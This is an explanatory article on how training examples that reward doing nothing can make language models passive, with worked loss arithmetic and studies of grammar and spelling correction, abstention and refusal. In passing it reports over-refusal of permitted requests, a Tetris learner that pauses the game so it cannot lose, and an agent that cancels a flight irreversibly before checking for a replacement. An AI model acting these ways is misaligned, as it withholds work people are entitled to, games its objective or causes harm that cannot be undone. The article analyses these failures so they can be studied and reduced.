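# How training examples meant to prevent over-correction can teach a model to do nothing

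## What is a no-op shortcut, and why would anyone train a model to do nothing?

A language model that corrects text, answers questions or operates software must first judge correctly whether the input calls for action. Many models act too readily. Proofreading models rewrite sentences that were fine, question-answering models invent answers, and software agents carry out instructions they should have questioned. Developers often respond by adding training examples in which the right response is to leave things alone. These examples can teach the model when to hold back, but they can also make it do less of everything, including the work its developers wanted.

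When correcting grammar, large language models tend to polish sentences that contain no errors. To prevent this, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, trained Gemma 2, an open model from Google, partly on sentences it should leave unchanged. An ordinary training pair turns "Alice have a cat." into "Alice has a cat.", but these pairs have "Alice has a cat." as both input and output. In one experiment, the last stage of training contained only correct sentences, and the researchers varied the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. At the lowest rate, the model made 58% of the corrections that human annotators had made in a set of learners' English. At a rate five times higher, it made 25%. The share of its edits that agreed with the annotators rose from 66% to 80%, so the model had become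 more careful in one sense, but it also left three quarters of the errors uncorrected, which the training was not meant to teach.

Over-correction is changing, refusing or intervening when the input doesn't call for it. A no-op, a term from computing, is a response that changes nothing, and a leave-it-alone example is a training example whose correct response is a no-op. In text editing, this is an unchanged pair, like the one about Alice and her cat. The developer hopes these examples will teach the intended judgment, which is the ability to tell which inputs need action. A no-op shortcut is a policy that fits the examples without that judgment, either by acting less in general or by reacting to some superficial feature of the input.

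The no-op looks different from task to task:

- Copied text: a proofreading model receives a correct sentence and returns it word for word.
- A kept answer: a model that gave 42 checks its working and gives 42 again.
- "I don't know": a model admits that it cannot name the mayor of a small town in 1931.
- Refusal: a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent.
- Silence: an assistant that listens in on a meeting stays quiet until someone needs it.

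Any of these can be the right response or the wrong one. Abstention, or declining to answer because the answer is likely to be wrong, is useful when the model would have been wrong. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), developers usually teach it by finding out which questions a model answers correctly, then training it to answer those and decline the rest. A model trained this way can decline too often. Refusal becomes over-refusal when the model declines a request it could properly have met. Keeping a wrong answer is also a fault, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) traced this habit to the make-up of the training data. Fine-tuning on worked solutions that included mistakes and their corrections reduced the models' failure to correct their own errors by 76%.

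The case for restraint is strongest when a mistake cannot be undone. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled first, found that no suitable seat existed, and then reported the failure to a traveller who now had no flight. It is reasonable to try to train this behaviour out of a model, and to use examples of doing nothing to do so.

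### How developers train and score such models

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on inputs paired with target responses. The model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token of the target. The loss is 0.01 for a token given a probability of 99%, 0.69 for one given 50%, and 4.6 for one given 1%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so if a model returns a correct sentence unchanged, the loss is equally low whether the model detected that the grammar was sound or had only become less likely to edit.

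Reinforcement learning doesn't use a target response. The model generates its own responses, and a program, a person or another model gives each one a number called the reward. Training then makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The developers have to decide what reward to give for doing nothing. If a wrong answer loses points and an abstention doesn't, abstaining is the safe choice for a model that is often wrong.

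Scoring needs two numbers because a model can edit too much or too little. Precision is the share of the model's edits that also appear in a human reference correction. Recall is the share of the reference's edits that the model makes. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) gives an example in which the two differ. A learner's sentence contains the phrase "when the semester start" and says that students "can not get away from" the beach and other pleasures. The reference changes "start" to "starts" and "away from" to "over". Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, corrected the verb, but it also contracted "can not", put "the" before "beach" and gave "travelling" its American spelling. If we leave out the irrelevant text it then added, one of its four edits matches the reference, so precision is 1/4.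 It made one of the reference's two edits, so recall is 1/2.

Goto and colleagues then had the model produce eight versions and kept only the edits that appeared in at least seven. Only "starts" met that threshold, so recall was still 1/2, but precision rose to 1.

High recall with low precision is how over-correction shows up in scores, as *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) puts it, and under-correction shows the reverse. The standard summary in grammar correction is the F0.5 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

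F0.5 = (1 + 0.5²) × P × R / (0.5² × P + R) = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The 0.5 means that recall gets half the weight of precision. On the learner's sentence, the model's first attempt scores 0.28 and the filtered version 0.83. The weighting reflects a judgement that a false correction harms a language learner more than a missed error does. That judgement is sensible, but it makes F0.5 less sensitive to under-correction. In the experiment with Gemma 2, recall fell by more than half between the gentlest and the strongest setting, while F0.5 fell only from 64 to 55. The F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, works out at 62 and 38 for the same models. F0.5 does penalise complete inaction, since a model that never edits scores zero.

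### Shortcut learning

The no-op shortcut is one kind of shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data resembling the training data but fails under conditions where the intended rule would still hold. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could sort new pictures with this layout, but it dropped to random guessing once the positions changed. It had learned location, where a person would have used shape, and nothing in the training set favoured shape because both rules gave the right answer every time.

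Larger systems do the same with messier data. Image classifiers recognise cows by the grass around them and fail when the cow stands on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues give an example that is itself a no-op. An algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game, because a paused game cannot be lost.

Part of the explanation is the training loss. According to Geirhos and colleagues, cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Ye and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, that the average training loss doesn't depend on which feature the model uses, so training doesn't discourage a misleading feature as long as it predicts the answer. In language models, misleading features include formatting patterns and particular words (Singh, 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with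 Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*).

Using a larger model does not clearly solve the problem. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on models that learn a task from examples in the prompt and found that larger models were no less prone to shortcuts, and in several studies were more prone. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 44 open models decide whether to act. Within a model family, larger models were better at telling warranted actions from unwarranted ones, but size did not determine a model's general readiness to act.

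The analogy with stars and moons is imperfect. Location solved that training task completely, whereas a general reluctance to edit is an easy but only partial fit to a training set that also contains flawed sentences, because every error the model ignores adds to the loss. Relying on a surface cue is closer to the classic pattern. If a developer takes the correct sentences from published books and the flawed ones from learners' essays, the rule "leave bookish prose alone" may fit nearly all the training data but fail on a badly proofread novel.

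### Four outcomes that look like caution

Suppose a proofreading model is given 100 flawed sentences and 100 clean ones, and edits 90 of the flawed sentences and 50 of the clean ones. Its developer adds unchanged pairs to the training data and retrains it. The invented figures below show four possible results.

| | Flawed sentences edited | Clean sentences edited |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90 | 50 |
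| Learned restraint | 90 | 10 |
| Threshold shift | 50 | 10 |
| Reliance on a surface cue | 90 on familiar text, few where the cue misleads | 10 on familiar text, many where the cue is missing |
| Collapse | 1 | 0 |

Learned restraint is the only outcome the developer wanted, because the model stops making needless edits but still makes the needed ones. Every retrained model looks like a success on familiar clean sentences, so a finding that a model has become "more cautious" doesn't count for or against leave-it-alone examples until we know which of these rows it belongs in.

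Liu and colleagues designed their benchmark so that an agent can score well only by showing this sort of restraint. Each of its 263 pairs contains two nearly identical tasks that differ only in the detail that determines whether the agent should act. The agent gets credit only if it acts on the task that calls for action and abstains on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random cannot score above 25%. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 got fewer than half right. Models' skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to their skill at abstaining from them.

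In a threshold shift, the model still ranks cases by how much they need action but needs stronger evidence before it acts. Dong and colleagues describe this with two terms from signal-detection theory. Sensitivity is how well the model separates the cases, and the criterion is how much evidence it requires. In the table's threshold-shift row, the model has exactly the same sensitivity as before retraining, and only its criterion has changed. Models with different criteria can have similar accuracy. On a benchmark about when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found two small models with almost identical balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. They also shifted a model's criterion, with no significant change in sensitivity, by pushing its internal activations in a chosen direction and then training it to imitate the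 altered version.

Abstention training can have much the same effect. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Fine-tuning raised one 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered. The paper concludes that such training moves models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining rather than improving it. However, the model had learned to abstain whenever the documents did not state the answer, while the benchmark also accepted answers from the model's own knowledge, so some of the abstentions counted against it were correct under its training rule.

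A model that relies on a surface cue to decide whether to act may seem to have good judgment until the cue no longer matches the need for action. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examined the harmless wording that surrounds a harmful request in safety training. For example, removing "threatening" from a request for help with writing a threatening letter to a neighbour leaves a harmless request. But a model that saw such phrasing mainly in requests it was trained to refuse may learn to refuse because of the phrasing itself. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they rejected were closer to these leftover phrases than the harmless requests they accepted. The format of a question can also be a cue. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models sometimes choose "Unknown" on questions they can answer because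 the prompt offers it as an option.

In the extreme case, called collapse, the model takes the no-op on nearly every input, including those it could have handled. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how this can happen in reinforcement learning that penalises errors and gives abstaining a reward of zero.

A model can become passive without being trained on examples of text that should be left alone. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to repair machine translations from English into Sinhala. On literary text, a model copied the translation word for word in 71.5% of 200 sampled cases, although all 200 needed an edit. The researchers suspect the cause was inconsistent training data, because about half of the human corrections to the literary texts were purely stylistic and gave the model little evidence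 of what counted as an error. On news and encyclopedia text, where the corrections were more consistent, the model's edits improved the translations on average.

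## When does doing nothing minimise the loss?

Under cross-entropy, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning, a model almost never minimises its loss by always doing nothing, even if most training examples are no-ops. This affects which remedies make sense.

Suppose a proofreading model makes one decision per sentence, to edit or not to edit, and has to make it without seeing the sentence. A share q of the training sentences need no edit, and the model gives the no-op the same probability p every time. Its average loss is

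−q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. If 90% of the examples are no-ops, the best blind prediction is a 90% chance of a no-op, and the loss is 0.325. Greater confidence makes things worse. At 99.9% the loss is 0.69, no better than giving both options a probability of one half, and at 100% it is infinite, because the model then gives zero probability to every edit in the training data. So the best predictor that ignores its input outputs the base rate, which is the frequency of no-ops in training.

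Complete inaction comes from the next step, decoding, which turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable output, so if the base rate of no-ops is above one half, it leaves every sentence unchanged. Random sampling from the same probabilities would edit one sentence in ten, regardless of which ones needed it.

When 90% of the examples need no edit, always doing nothing is the best policy that ignores the input under 0-1 loss, which counts each wrong decision as 1 and each right one as 0. It is wrong on 10% of the examples, while a model that chose to do nothing at random 90% of the time would be wrong on 18%. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, reject ordinary error as a measure for imbalanced data because a predictor that always names the majority class scores well on it. They use balanced error,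 the average of the error rates on each class. A proofreader that never edits has an ordinary error of 10% on this mix and a balanced error of 50%.

A model that could tell flawed sentences from clean ones perfectly would have zero loss, whatever the mix. Learning to tell them apart can therefore lower the loss by at most the base-rate predictor's loss. That is 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per decision when half the examples are no-ops, 0.325 when 90% are, and 0.056 when 99% are. As the share of no-ops rises above half, telling the cases apart can lower the average loss by less and less.

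Whether the remaining saving is enough depends on how complicated the judgment is. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as compression that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the training labels with its help. A complicated rule beats a simple one only if the loss it saves per example, multiplied by the number of examples, exceeds its extra description length. In experiments on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours, the features that the networks relied on changed with the amount of data as the theory predicted.

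Suppose the judgment takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the base rate does. In a balanced set, it saves one bit per decision, which offsets the extra description length after 1,000 examples. With 90% no-ops, it saves 0.47 bits per decision and needs about 2,100 examples. This comparison holds the dataset size fixed, but adding clean sentences makes the dataset larger. If a developer keeps 500 flawed sentences and raises the number of clean ones from 500 to 4,500, the total saving rises from 1,000 bits to about 2,300, and the judgment becomes more worth learning. If the number of training steps stays the same, though, the model sees no more examples than before, so the lower saving per decision reduces the total.

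### How the mix ratio changes a decision

Real models do look at the sentence, but their evidence is imperfect. Imagine a cue, such as an unusual preposition, that appears in 80% of flawed sentences and 20% of clean ones. When it appears, it is evidence of 4 to 1 for an error. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose a cue is four times as likely to appear in a sentence with an error as in one without. In a balanced mix, the prior odds of an error are 1 to 1, so the cue raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. When 90% of the examples are no-ops, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The cue is just as informative, but it raises the odds only to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31, so a model that decodes greedily leaves the sentence unchanged.

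| Mix ratio | Evidence needed before the model edits | Probability of an error after 4-to-1 evidence | Most the judgment can save per decision (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 1 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| 75% | over 3 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.562 |
| 80% | over 4 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 90% | over 9 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.325 |
| 99% | over 99 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.056 |

The model trained on 90% no-ops may still have learned to use the cue. If so, it assigns an error a probability of 0.31 when the cue is present and 0.03 when it is absent, which lowers its average loss from 0.325 to 0.252. Both probabilities are below one half, so the model makes no edits in either case. It therefore appears to have collapsed, although internally it has only undergone a threshold shift.

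Elkan (2001) proved in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a developer can change a classifier's effective decision threshold by multiplying the number of negative examples, here the clean sentences, by a suitable factor. If the classifier normally acts at a probability of one half, multiplying by t / (1 − t) gives a threshold of t. Going from a balanced mix to 90% no-ops gives the model nine times as many clean sentences for each flawed one. This is equivalent to making a model trained on balanced data edit only when it is at least 90% sure that a sentence is flawed.

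Elkan also derived the right threshold for acting, given how much harm each kind of mistake does. If correct decisions do no harm, the threshold is the harm from a needless action divided by the combined harm from a needless action and a missed one. A threshold of 90% is right if a needless edit does nine times as much harm as a missed error. Someone who chose the mix ratio because clean text was cheap to collect has judged the relative harm of these mistakes without meaning to. Loss weights in models that decide at every moment whether to speak, and the reward for abstaining in reinforcement learning, can have the same effect.

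The theorem assumes that only the proportions change and that clean sentences, as a group, look the same as before. A developer who takes the extra clean sentences from a different source breaks that assumption.

### Moving the threshold

If the model has learned to use the evidence, the developer can fix its behaviour without retraining it, by lowering the probability of error above which it makes an edit. Greedy decoding sets this threshold at 0.5. If 90% of the training examples were no-ops, a threshold of 0.1 restores the decisions of a model trained on a balanced mix, including the edit to the sentence with a probability of 0.31.

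Menon and colleagues do this by subtracting from each option's score the logarithm of its frequency in training. In the example, the log-odds score for an error is ln(4/9), or −0.81. The correction adds ln(9), or 2.20, which restores the original evidence of ln(4), or 1.39. In practice they also tune the size of the correction, because neural networks' probabilities are often unreliable.

Moving the threshold back isn't always right. Suppose the users' text is also 90% clean and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With a threshold of 0.1, the model edits 80% of the flawed sentences and 20% of the clean ones, so it makes the right decision 80% of the time. Doing nothing is right 90% of the time, so it is the better policy when the evidence is this weak. A developer who wants more corrections at the same precision has to give the model better evidence. The lower threshold makes sense when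 users' text contains more errors than the training data did, or when missed errors are worse than unnecessary edits.

Developers have adjusted thresholds in language systems for years. In *GECToR*, Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues (2020) built a grammar corrector that labels each word with an edit or a "keep" tag. After training, they added a fixed bonus to the probability of the "keep" tag and required a minimum probability of error before the system changed a sentence. On a standard test, precision rose from 66.7% to 77.5% and recall fell from 49.9% to 40.2%. They wanted a more cautious system, but a developer whose model is too cautious could make the opposite adjustment.

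A model that writes free text has no "keep" tag, so its developer must create something similar. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to begin every reply with a marker showing whether it was about to refuse or respond. They could then trade correct refusals against mistaken ones in a single trained model by changing the threshold on the refusal marker's probability. They note that the usual alternative is to train several models on different proportions of refusals and pick one. A proofreading model that only writes out the corrected text has no such single number to adjust, because its decision to edit is spread over all the tokens it produces.

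Changing the threshold doesn't help a model that never learned to tell flawed sentences from clean ones. If the model gives every sentence a 10% chance of containing an error, it edits nothing at a threshold of 0.11 and everything at 0.09. Editing at random can produce any rate in between, but the rate is the same for clean and flawed sentences. In Dong and colleagues' terms, adjusting the criterion can't make up for a lack of sensitivity. So before changing the training data of a model that has stopped editing, it is worth checking whether its probabilities of editing are higher for flawed sentences than for clean ones.

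### Nearly every target token is a copy

Models that edit text usually make their choices token by token, and the loss is averaged over tokens. If a 20-token sentence has one wrong token, and the correction replaces it with a single right one, 19 of the 20 target tokens (95%) are copies of the input. If a developer mixes such sentences equally with unchanged pairs of the same length, the share of copies rises to 39 in 40, or 97.5%. A model that copies everything therefore predicts 97.5% of the tokens correctly while correcting nothing. To do this, the model has to read the sentence but doesn't have to detect whether it is right.

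Only half the training pairs here are unchanged, but the prior odds against a change at any given position are 39 to 1. If 90% of the pairs were unchanged, the odds would be 199 to 1. For a glaring mistake like "Alice have a cat", a competent language model may well have strong enough evidence to overcome those odds. The prior matters more in doubtful cases, such as a missing article or an odd preposition.

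Greedy decoding also favours copying, because a wrong token often has several plausible replacements. Suppose the input contains "have", and the model gives "have" a probability of 40%, "has" 35% and "had" 25%. The model assigns a 60% probability to "have" being wrong, but still copies it because it is the most probable token.

In *Mask the Correct Tokens*, Shen, Leng and colleagues (2022) put the share of copied tokens in ordinary correction data at about 90% and tested whether more copying does harm. They trained a model to correct the output of Mandarin speech recognition, keeping the number of errors in the training data fixed while adding increasing numbers of pairs whose input and target were identical. The word error rate on the test set rose steadily. That fits the arithmetic, but word error rate counts both missed errors and needless changes, so the result doesn't show directly that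 the model had become more passive.

Shen and colleagues also tried leaving copied tokens out of the loss, ignoring a growing share of the correct tokens, but the error rate rose again. A model has to learn what correct text looks like as well as how to fix errors, and the copied tokens carry some of that information. The method they settled on keeps every token in the loss but hides some of the correct ones in the input, so the model has to work them out from context instead of copying them. It raised the correction F1 score of BERT, an older language model from Google, from 64.2 to 68.3 on one Chinese spelling test. The gain depended on how many of the correct tokens they hid, and it disappeared at 10% and at 50%.

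### Why the shortcut may come first

Early learning matters too, because training may stop before the model minimises the loss. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks first learn the best constant answer, which for a proofreader would be the base rate, and only later use the input. They proved this for simplified networks with linear layers and a bias term, a number added regardless of the input. They also saw it in image classifiers and in people who learned a categorisation task over three days. Language models behave similarly. Their predictions correlate with the overall frequencies of single words very early in training, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training.

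*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, networks' predictions often move back towards the best constant answer, the single output that would minimise training loss if the network ignored its input. If this also happens to a proofreading model trained mostly on pairs that need no correction, it would tend to go back to copying when given an unfamiliar kind of text.

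A high share of no-ops can prolong the early phase. In a simple logistic model that has learned the base rate but doesn't yet use a cue, the first gradient step changes the cue's weight in proportion to two factors. One is the difference in how often the cue appears in flawed and clean sentences. The other is the share of flawed sentences times the share of clean ones, which is 0.25 in a balanced mix, 0.09 with 90% no-ops and about 0.01 with 99%.

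The rarer class can get worse before it improves. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a network on data in which one class outnumbered the other 60 to 1. Early in training, the network recognised every example of the common class and none of the rare one. They explain this by comparing the two classes' gradients. If the common class's gradient is C times as long as the rare one's, a small training step lowers the rare class's loss only when the cosine of the angle between the gradients is greater than −1/C. The angle can be anything below 180 degrees when C is 1, but it must be below about 96 degrees when C is 9, so even a mild conflict between the gradients makes the rare class worse.

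Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, saw the same pattern on most of 30 imbalanced datasets. The networks' accuracy on the rare class fell to 0% early in training but eventually reached 100% on the training data. On new data, it generally stayed below the accuracy on the common class, which suggests that the networks had memorised many of the rare examples.

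A model can also take a long time to leave a solution that serves only the majority. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on only the common class's examples, then continued training on all the data, about 3% of which belonged to the rare class. The network needed 469 passes through the data to reach the corresponding solution for the full set, although the two solutions' parameters differed by only 0.6%. Fine-tuning a language model typically lasts a few passes, but the model starts with a good knowledge of grammar and may have much less to learn than the small networks in these experiments, most of which were trained from scratch.

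Two further ideas explain why an easy rule might block a harder one, though they apply more to surface cues than to general passivity. One is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made pictures by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the picture, but the networks used only the digit. On some artificial datasets, they relied on the simplest feature even when another was more accurate. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reported a way of finding networks that do use the photograph, so the bias can be overcome.

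The first feature a model learns can slow its learning of the next, an effect that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls gradient starvation. Under cross-entropy, an example's influence on training shrinks as the model becomes confident of the right answer. Once the model can answer most examples confidently using one feature, those examples contribute little to learning any other. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves for a simplified network with two linked features that strengthening the dominant one weakens the response to the other. It also proposes penalising large output scores as a remedy, so that examples keep some of their influence.

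A shortcut can keep a model from learning to judge which sentences need editing only if the shortcut gives the right answer, as a surface cue may do on nearly all the training data. A general reluctance to edit doesn't prevent that learning in the same way. A model that has learned only that 90% of sentences need no edit still has a loss of 2.3 on each flawed sentence, so training on those sentences keeps pushing it to change.

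Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case in which this pressure was strong enough to make imbalance useful. Their models had to say whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even, and the parity of the largest number served as a shortcut. None of 30 two-layer models learned the true rule when the shortcut was right for half of the training examples, and so uninformative, but 23 of 30 did when it was right for 90%. The researchers explain that the models soon mastered the examples that fitted the shortcut, after which the exceptions dominated the gradient. The effect was reversed in the smallest one-layer models, where ten of 30 learned the rule at 50% and none at 90%. The task is artificial, and the researchers haven't confirmed the mechanism by intervening on it, but the result is a good reason not to treat imbalance as harmful in itself.

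### What the loss still favours

If flawed and clean sentences are distinguishable and the model has enough capacity, the intended judgment has a lower loss than any constant prediction, whatever the mix, as long as the training data contains both. Even a weak cue lowers the loss a little, as the example with 4-to-1 evidence showed. When the two kinds of sentence are fully separable, their proportions don't affect which solution is best, because a model that gets everything right has a loss near zero however the developer weights the examples. Menon and colleagues point out that reweighting the loss does little in such cases for the same reason. One of the datasets that Mustapha and colleagues used had 110 common examples for every rare one, but its classes were unusually well separated. The network learned both classes at the same pace and did well on both in testing.

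A low training loss still doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the judgment, because it can also reach a low loss by memorising the flawed sentences. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a language model's loss drops as soon as the model picks up an easy pattern, even if it has learned nothing deeper.

Never editing minimises cross-entropy when the mix ratio is 100%, meaning that every training sentence is already correct. The last training stage in the experiment by Staruch and colleagues used only correct sentences. A model that never edits and a model with perfect judgment would both have had a loss of zero, so that stage did not favour either, and any ability to correct errors had to be retained from earlier training.

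## Do models that correct text learn to copy it?

A model that corrects text gets far more practice at copying than at correcting, even without any unchanged pairs in its training data. *Improving Grammatical Error Correction via Pre-Training a Copy-Augmented Architecture with Unlabeled Data* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that people left 83%, 84% and 96.5% of the words unchanged when they corrected three collections of learners' English.

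Some correctors trained on many copied sentences learned to copy correct sentences while still editing flawed ones, but translation systems trained on only a small share of such sentences began to copy most of their input.

### Memorised corrections

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Masked Language Modeling for Chinese Spelling Correction*, studied a task in which most errors replace one character with another that sounds or looks similar. The input and output have the same length, so the model makes one decision per character. Bayes' rule splits that decision into two parts:

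P(yᵢ | X) ∝ P(yᵢ | x₋ᵢ) × P(xᵢ | yᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

Here X is the sentence as typed, xᵢ is the character typed at position i, yᵢ is a candidate for the character the writer meant, and x₋ᵢ is the rest of the sentence. The first factor, the language model, measures how well the candidate fits the context. The second, the error model, measures how likely a writer who meant that candidate was to type xᵢ.

The error model makes copying the default. *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (Qiao, Zhou and Li, 2025) reproduces the figures from an earlier corrector, which assigns a probability of 0.962 to typing the intended character, 0.023 to typing one with the same pronunciation, and 0.004 to typing one with a similar shape. In its basic form, this corrector replaces a character with one that sounds the same only if the language model finds the new sentence at least 42 times as probable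 as the original. For a character with a similar shape, the ratio is about 240. Glaring errors can produce ratios this large, but only if the language model is good.

Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT on this task gave it a strong error model and a weak language model. They split a standard test, SIGHAN-15, by whether each pair of wrong and right characters had appeared in training. F1 was 64.1 on those that had and 6.3 on the others, where recall was 4.4%.

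In one example, the training data changed the Chinese words for "stiff" and "raw" to the word for "sound", which is written or pronounced similarly. Memorising these corrections made the model miss some errors and change some correct words. It missed a sentence in which "shadow" should have been "sound", because it had never seen that correction, and it changed "stiff" to "sound" in a sentence where "stiff" was right.

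Wu and colleagues concluded that the model memorised corrections and that its inaction elsewhere resulted from this, so it isn't quite a no-op shortcut. The inaction was also only partial, whereas a model that had only learned to copy would have made no corrections. Precision on unseen pairs was 10.7%, which together with the recall implies that for every 100 corrections needed, the model made about 41 and got four right. On familiar pairs it made about 77 and got 57 right.

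BERT scored 45.6 on the unseen pairs without any fine-tuning, but it only had to fill gaps, because the researchers had replaced each wrong character with a mask, a placeholder for a missing token. It couldn't overlook an error or change a correct character. The score shows that the context often contained enough information to identify the right character. Because the test didn't measure whether BERT could find the errors itself, the score isn't evidence that training destroyed that ability.

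During fine-tuning, the size of the gradient fell below 0.05 within the first few hundred steps, and F1 stopped rising at the same time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how easily a model can memorise common errors. Copied characters may also have contributed, because they are the easiest to predict, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

### Hiding the correct characters

Shen and colleagues hide some of the correct characters in the input during fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues do the same, replacing a random 20% of them with a mask symbol. Filling these gaps trains the language model. The mask symbol never occurs in real text, so it doesn't give the model false information about which characters people mistype.

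On three sets of texts, the dedicated mask raised average F1 from 46.6 to 51.3, but using the ordinary symbol for an unknown character as the mask lowered it to 43.8. Unlike the dedicated mask, that symbol occurs in normal input, and Wu and colleagues think the model learned to treat unknown characters as likely errors.

On SIGHAN-15, masking raised precision from 73.0% to 76.7% and recall from 72.6% to 79.1%. Shifting the threshold normally raises one and lowers the other, so a rise in both suggests that the model's decisions improved. The most striking gain was on legal texts from the ECSpell collection, where F1 on unseen pairs rose from 10.0 to 65.9. However, Qiao and colleagues found that target sentences from ECSpell's test set had leaked into its training data. Masking trains a model to fill gaps in the sentences it sees, so it may have benefited from the leak more than ordinary fine-tuning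 did.

The gain was much smaller on LEMON, which Wu and colleagues built from more than 22,000 examples of everyday writing. BERT's average F1 across LEMON's seven subject areas and SIGHAN rose from 45.5 to 48.9. All five models they tried improved in every area, so the effect seems real but modest.

Shen and colleagues also tested their version on English grammar. On CoNLL-2014, a standard test of learners' writing, precision rose from 64.9% to 67.2% and recall from 26.6% to 30.0%. When correcting the output of speech recognition, their version lowered the word error rate only from 4.16% to 4.10%. On SIGHAN-15, recall rose by almost five points but precision fell by nearly one, so part of that improvement may have come from editing more often.

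The two teams got different results with small amounts of masking. Shen and colleagues saw no gain at 10%, but Wu and colleagues got about two thirds of the gain on unseen errors in the legal texts by masking 5% of the correct characters. The leak in ECSpell makes the second result harder to interpret.

The survey *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025) lists masking as a remedy for over-correction. Masking can also remedy passivity, because a model that relies on memorised pairs instead of context makes both kinds of mistake.

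Masking has not solved the problem completely. Qiao and colleagues used it to train small correctors, starting from 34 million artificial sentences, but the correctors still made corrections that didn't suit the context. They improved the results by combining the small corrector's probabilities at each step with those of a 7-billion-parameter language model that they had not fine-tuned. On LEMON, F1 rose from 50.6 to 61.0, and the rate of false alarms on correct text fell from 11.7% to 5.6%.

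This worked best with a base model, one trained only to predict text. When Qiao and colleagues used the chat version of the same model, recall on LEMON's excerpts from novels fell from 41% to 23%, while precision rose from 64% to 83%. They think that chat training and the instruction to correct errors had weakened the model's ability to recognize fluent text. The combined system made far fewer changes, even though no unchanged pairs had been added to its training data.

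### Which tokens should count in the loss?

Recent work on larger models has studied a related question in diffusion language models. These models start with a text in which masks replace some or all of the tokens, and they can fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Standard training computes the loss only on the masked positions. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) points out that the model therefore gets no direct training in correcting a wrong visible token, or in keeping a correct one when there are errors around it.

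In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) replaced 10% of the visible tokens with wrong ones and added a loss on those positions. They tested the models on short programs, each broken by changing one token. To repair a program, a model masks every token it gives a probability of 0.9 or less, then predicts those tokens again.

The training improved LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The token the model assigned the lowest probability was the actual error in 16.5% of cases before the training and 60.8% after it, compared with 15.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The share of programs repaired in one round rose from 55.1% to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

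Zhang and colleagues then used a smaller model, with half a billion parameters, and extended the loss to visible tokens that were already correct, which the model only has to copy. Every test program contained an error, but the model masked nothing in the first round for 53% of them, up from 44% without the extra loss. Repeated revision also lowered the share of programs repaired, from 20.4% after one round to 18.2% after four, whereas without the extra loss the share rose from 19.7% to 20.5%.

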